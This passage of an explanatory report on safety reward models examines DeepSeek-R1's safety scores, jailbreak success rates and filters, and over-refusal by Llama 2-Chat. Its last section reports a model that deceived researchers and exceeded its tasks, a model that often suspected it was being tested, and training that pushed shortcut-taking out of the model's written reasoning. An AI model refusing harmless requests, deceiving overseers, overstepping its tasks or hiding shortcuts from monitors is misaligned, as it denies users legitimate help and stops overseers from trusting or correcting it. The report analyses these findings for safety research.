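Only the first row gives much evidence about the safety reward, and that evidence is unfavorable. A quarter of R1's answers were unsafe, a larger share than for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model. With a jailbreak, R1's share rose to 85.9%. "Unsafe" is a broad category here, since the 28 kinds of harm range from terrorism to academic dishonesty, but V3 answered the same questions.

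Even so, the comparison with V3 doesn't show that the safety reward failed. R1 also learned to reason at length, which DeepSeek warns can make dangerous plans more workable, and the safety reward was used only briefly, at the end of training. R1 might have done even worse without that reward. To find out, DeepSeek would have had to retrain R1 without it, or with a combined reward.

The filter removed two thirds of the unsafe answers. Unsafe answers fell by 16.7 percentage points and refusals rose by 21.7, so safe answers also fell, by 5 points. The filtered service was safer with a jailbreak than without one. It refused 87.3% of jailbreak requests, perhaps because jailbreak instructions contain many suspicious words. All the questions concern risky topics, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter blocks harmless requests.

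The effect of a filter is easily mistaken for the safety of the model itself, as in DeepSeek's discussion of its results. DeepSeek writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on illegal behaviour and ethical issues. Those are R1's two best areas with the filter, at 6.6% and 6.9% unsafe answers. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions about illegal behaviour, its second-worst result.

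On HarmBench, the public test of harmful requests, R1's safety score was 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributes the low unfiltered score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, which R1 tried to supply. But hiding R1's reasoning raised that score to 58.0%. Although the safety reward had covered the reasoning as well as the answer, much objectionable reasoning evidently remained.

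Safety scores also depend on how refusals are counted. In another test, covering 50 languages, DeepSeek gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and 0 for an unsafe answer. A model that refused everything would score 80%, higher than R1 without its filter (74.2%) or GPT-4o (75.2%).

### The comparison with o3-mini

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) published the best-known outside test of DeepSeek-R1, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, within days of R1's release. They gave both models the same 1,260 unsafe prompts, which covered 14 kinds of harm in various writing styles. GPT-3.5 classified the answers, and the researchers checked every one it labeled unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%). R1's unsafe answers were also more detailed.

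The tenfold difference is weak evidence against DeepSeek's safety reward because the model in this test never trained on it. Arrieta and colleagues ran the "70B version" of R1 on their own server because the full model was too large. The only model of that size in DeepSeek's list is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples generated with R1, a process called distillation. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning for its distilled models, not reinforcement learning, so the safety reward could have influenced this one only through the examples.

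The safeguards also differed. DeepSeek's model ran without a filter, while OpenAI's interface rejected 565 of the 1,260 prompts (44.8%) as policy violations, apparently before o3-mini saw them. Arrieta and colleagues counted these rejections as safe and state that they tested OpenAI's whole system. Among the 695 prompts that got through, o3-mini's unsafe rate was 2.2%. The model would have matched the DeepSeek model's total if it had answered 24% of the blocked prompts unsafely. That seems high for o3-mini, but the blocked prompts were presumably the most blatant, and how it would have answered them is unknown.

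The team's earlier results for older OpenAI models give a fairer comparison, because OpenAI's interface did not yet block prompts in this way. On the same prompts, GPT-3.5 flagged as unsafe 59 answers from GPT-4, 79 from GPT-4o and 161 from the distilled model. So the distilled model was probably less safe than its competitors, but by a factor of two or three rather than ten.

The distilled model's 12% and the full model's 25.2% come from different tests, so the gap between them does not show that the safety reward did harm. DeepSeek's own test, which produced the 25.2%, is much harsher. GPT-4o had 22% of its answers flagged in that test and 6% in the other.

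*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek's six distilled models, including those built on Llama, in Chinese and compared each with an earlier model. Four of the six were worse than the earlier model at recognising risky content in multiple-choice questions. But in five of the pairs, the earlier model was a chat version, while DeepSeek lists the plain pretrained version as the starting point, so these are not true before-and-after comparisons.

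The 70B model is the exception, with mixed results. Its accuracy at recognising risky content fell from 87.4% to 82.6%, but its rate of harmful answers to risky questions fell too, from 6.9% to 3.5%. Much of its remaining safety may come from Meta's training. If so, its results mainly show how well Meta's safety training persists after another company's fine-tuning.

According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania also tested the full R1 with 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench, and every one succeeded. The sample is small, but if R1 had resisted even 6% of such attacks, all 50 would have been unlikely to succeed. The result is closer to DeepSeek's own figure for R1 under jailbreak, 85.9%, than to any figure in the comparison with o3-mini.

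### Needless refusals by Llama 2-Chat

Llama 2-Chat, which Meta also trained with a separate safety reward model, got the opposite reception in 2023, with users complaining within days of its release about how much it refused. *Llama 2 follow-up*, an Interconnects newsletter article from that week, mentions a spicy mayonnaise recipe among the innocent requests the model turned down.

These complaints show that over-refusal was real but not how common it was, because people share absurd refusals rather than ordinary answers. In Meta's own tests, needless refusals were very rare on ordinary prompts but reached 27% on harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, so both Meta's claim that over-refusal was rare and the users' irritation could be justified.

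The cause is less clear. Interconnects reports a popular theory that Meta had run RLHF for too long. Reward models of the time matched only 65% to 75% of held-out human judgements, so a model trained for long enough could learn to exploit their mistakes, including any tendency to score refusals too highly. The newsletter also points to prompts on which Meta's two reward models gave very different scores, where the rule for combining them had to favour one score over the other.

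But it also raises the possibility that the hidden instructions people ran the model with were at fault. If so, a developer could fix much of the problem by deleting a paragraph of text, and the refusals would be weak evidence about the reward. Users' experience alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What developers disclose about their safety rewards

Outsiders could learn more from released systems if they knew how developers had trained them. Of the companies whose recent work earlier sections cover, DeepSeek and Meta described separate safety reward models in 2025. DeepSeek used its reward model to train R1, and Meta used one in an experiment with users' reactions.

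OpenAI has moved to basing its safety scores on written policies, first in its rule-based rewards and then in GPT-5's training. Both still score safety separately. This differs only partly from DeepSeek's approach, because DeepSeek's labels also followed written guidelines. But when a language model does the grading, a developer can revise the rules without collecting all the labels again. DeepSeek's filter already works this way, and DeepSeek advises other companies that use R1 to write their own standards for it.

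It is less clear whether Anthropic and Google use separate safety reward models. Anthropic's account of Claude 4's chat-based RLHF doesn't establish whether safety had its own reward model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions human preference data and "novel reinforcement learning techniques", which fits a combined reward, a separate one or a model judge equally well. The model training section of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is only about a page long.

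A good safety record from any of these companies is therefore hard to count as evidence for or against separate safety rewards, because anyone comparing the companies' methods through their products would have to guess what those methods were.

### How far to trust a good score

Three cases from late 2026 concern the more basic question of whether a good score on a safety test means the model is safe.

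On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

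This is partly reassuring, because a test that can stop a release is more useful than one that every model passes. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so even a leading developer with years of experience in safety training can't rely on its next version meeting its standard. The reported failures were in the model's conduct, and a count of harmful answers in chat could easily miss them.

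The case also shows that published scores come from a selected group. Models that fail badly enough never become products, so the scores of released models are weak evidence of how often training goes wrong. Selection can also make the released models look safer than they are. Suppose a developer trains five equally safe candidates, each of which gives unsafe answers 5% of the time, tests each on 200 prompts and releases the one with the best score. The released model's measured rate will typically be about 3%, through luck alone. A new test of that model would correct this, provided the developer doesn't use the result to choose again.

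The second case is a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model and found that in 96% of cases it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such findings as part of a wider problem for oversight.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. But it can consider the possibility without believing it, and it might behave the same either way. The test can't show which is true. At this rate, only 40 of 1,000 test cases would show how the model acts when it hasn't raised the possibility. If it behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still be as high as 7%. Those 40 cases may also be unusual, or the model may have suspected a test in them without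 writing it down.

So when measured harm falls after preference training, the model may have become safer, or it may have become better at recognising when it is being tested. Researchers can try to tell which by making tests more realistic or by comparing test results with records of real use. This doubt applies less to the older experiments with small models, since those models probably had little ability to recognise a test.

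Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured the problem by reading the model's reasoning would have recorded a large improvement.

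Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. DeepSeek made the opposite choice when it let R1's safety reward score the reasoning. If users can read the reasoning, bomb-making instructions there are harmful in themselves, so removing them helps. But when a model takes a shortcut, its reasoning is only evidence of the shortcut, and penalising that reasoning may leave the shortcut in place and make it harder to detect.

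The same doubt applies to AISI's 96%, which researchers could measure only because the model wrote down its suspicion. If training had discouraged Mythos 5.2 from mentioning tests, the figure might have been 10%, and the model would have looked more trustworthy even though it was just as suspicious. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.
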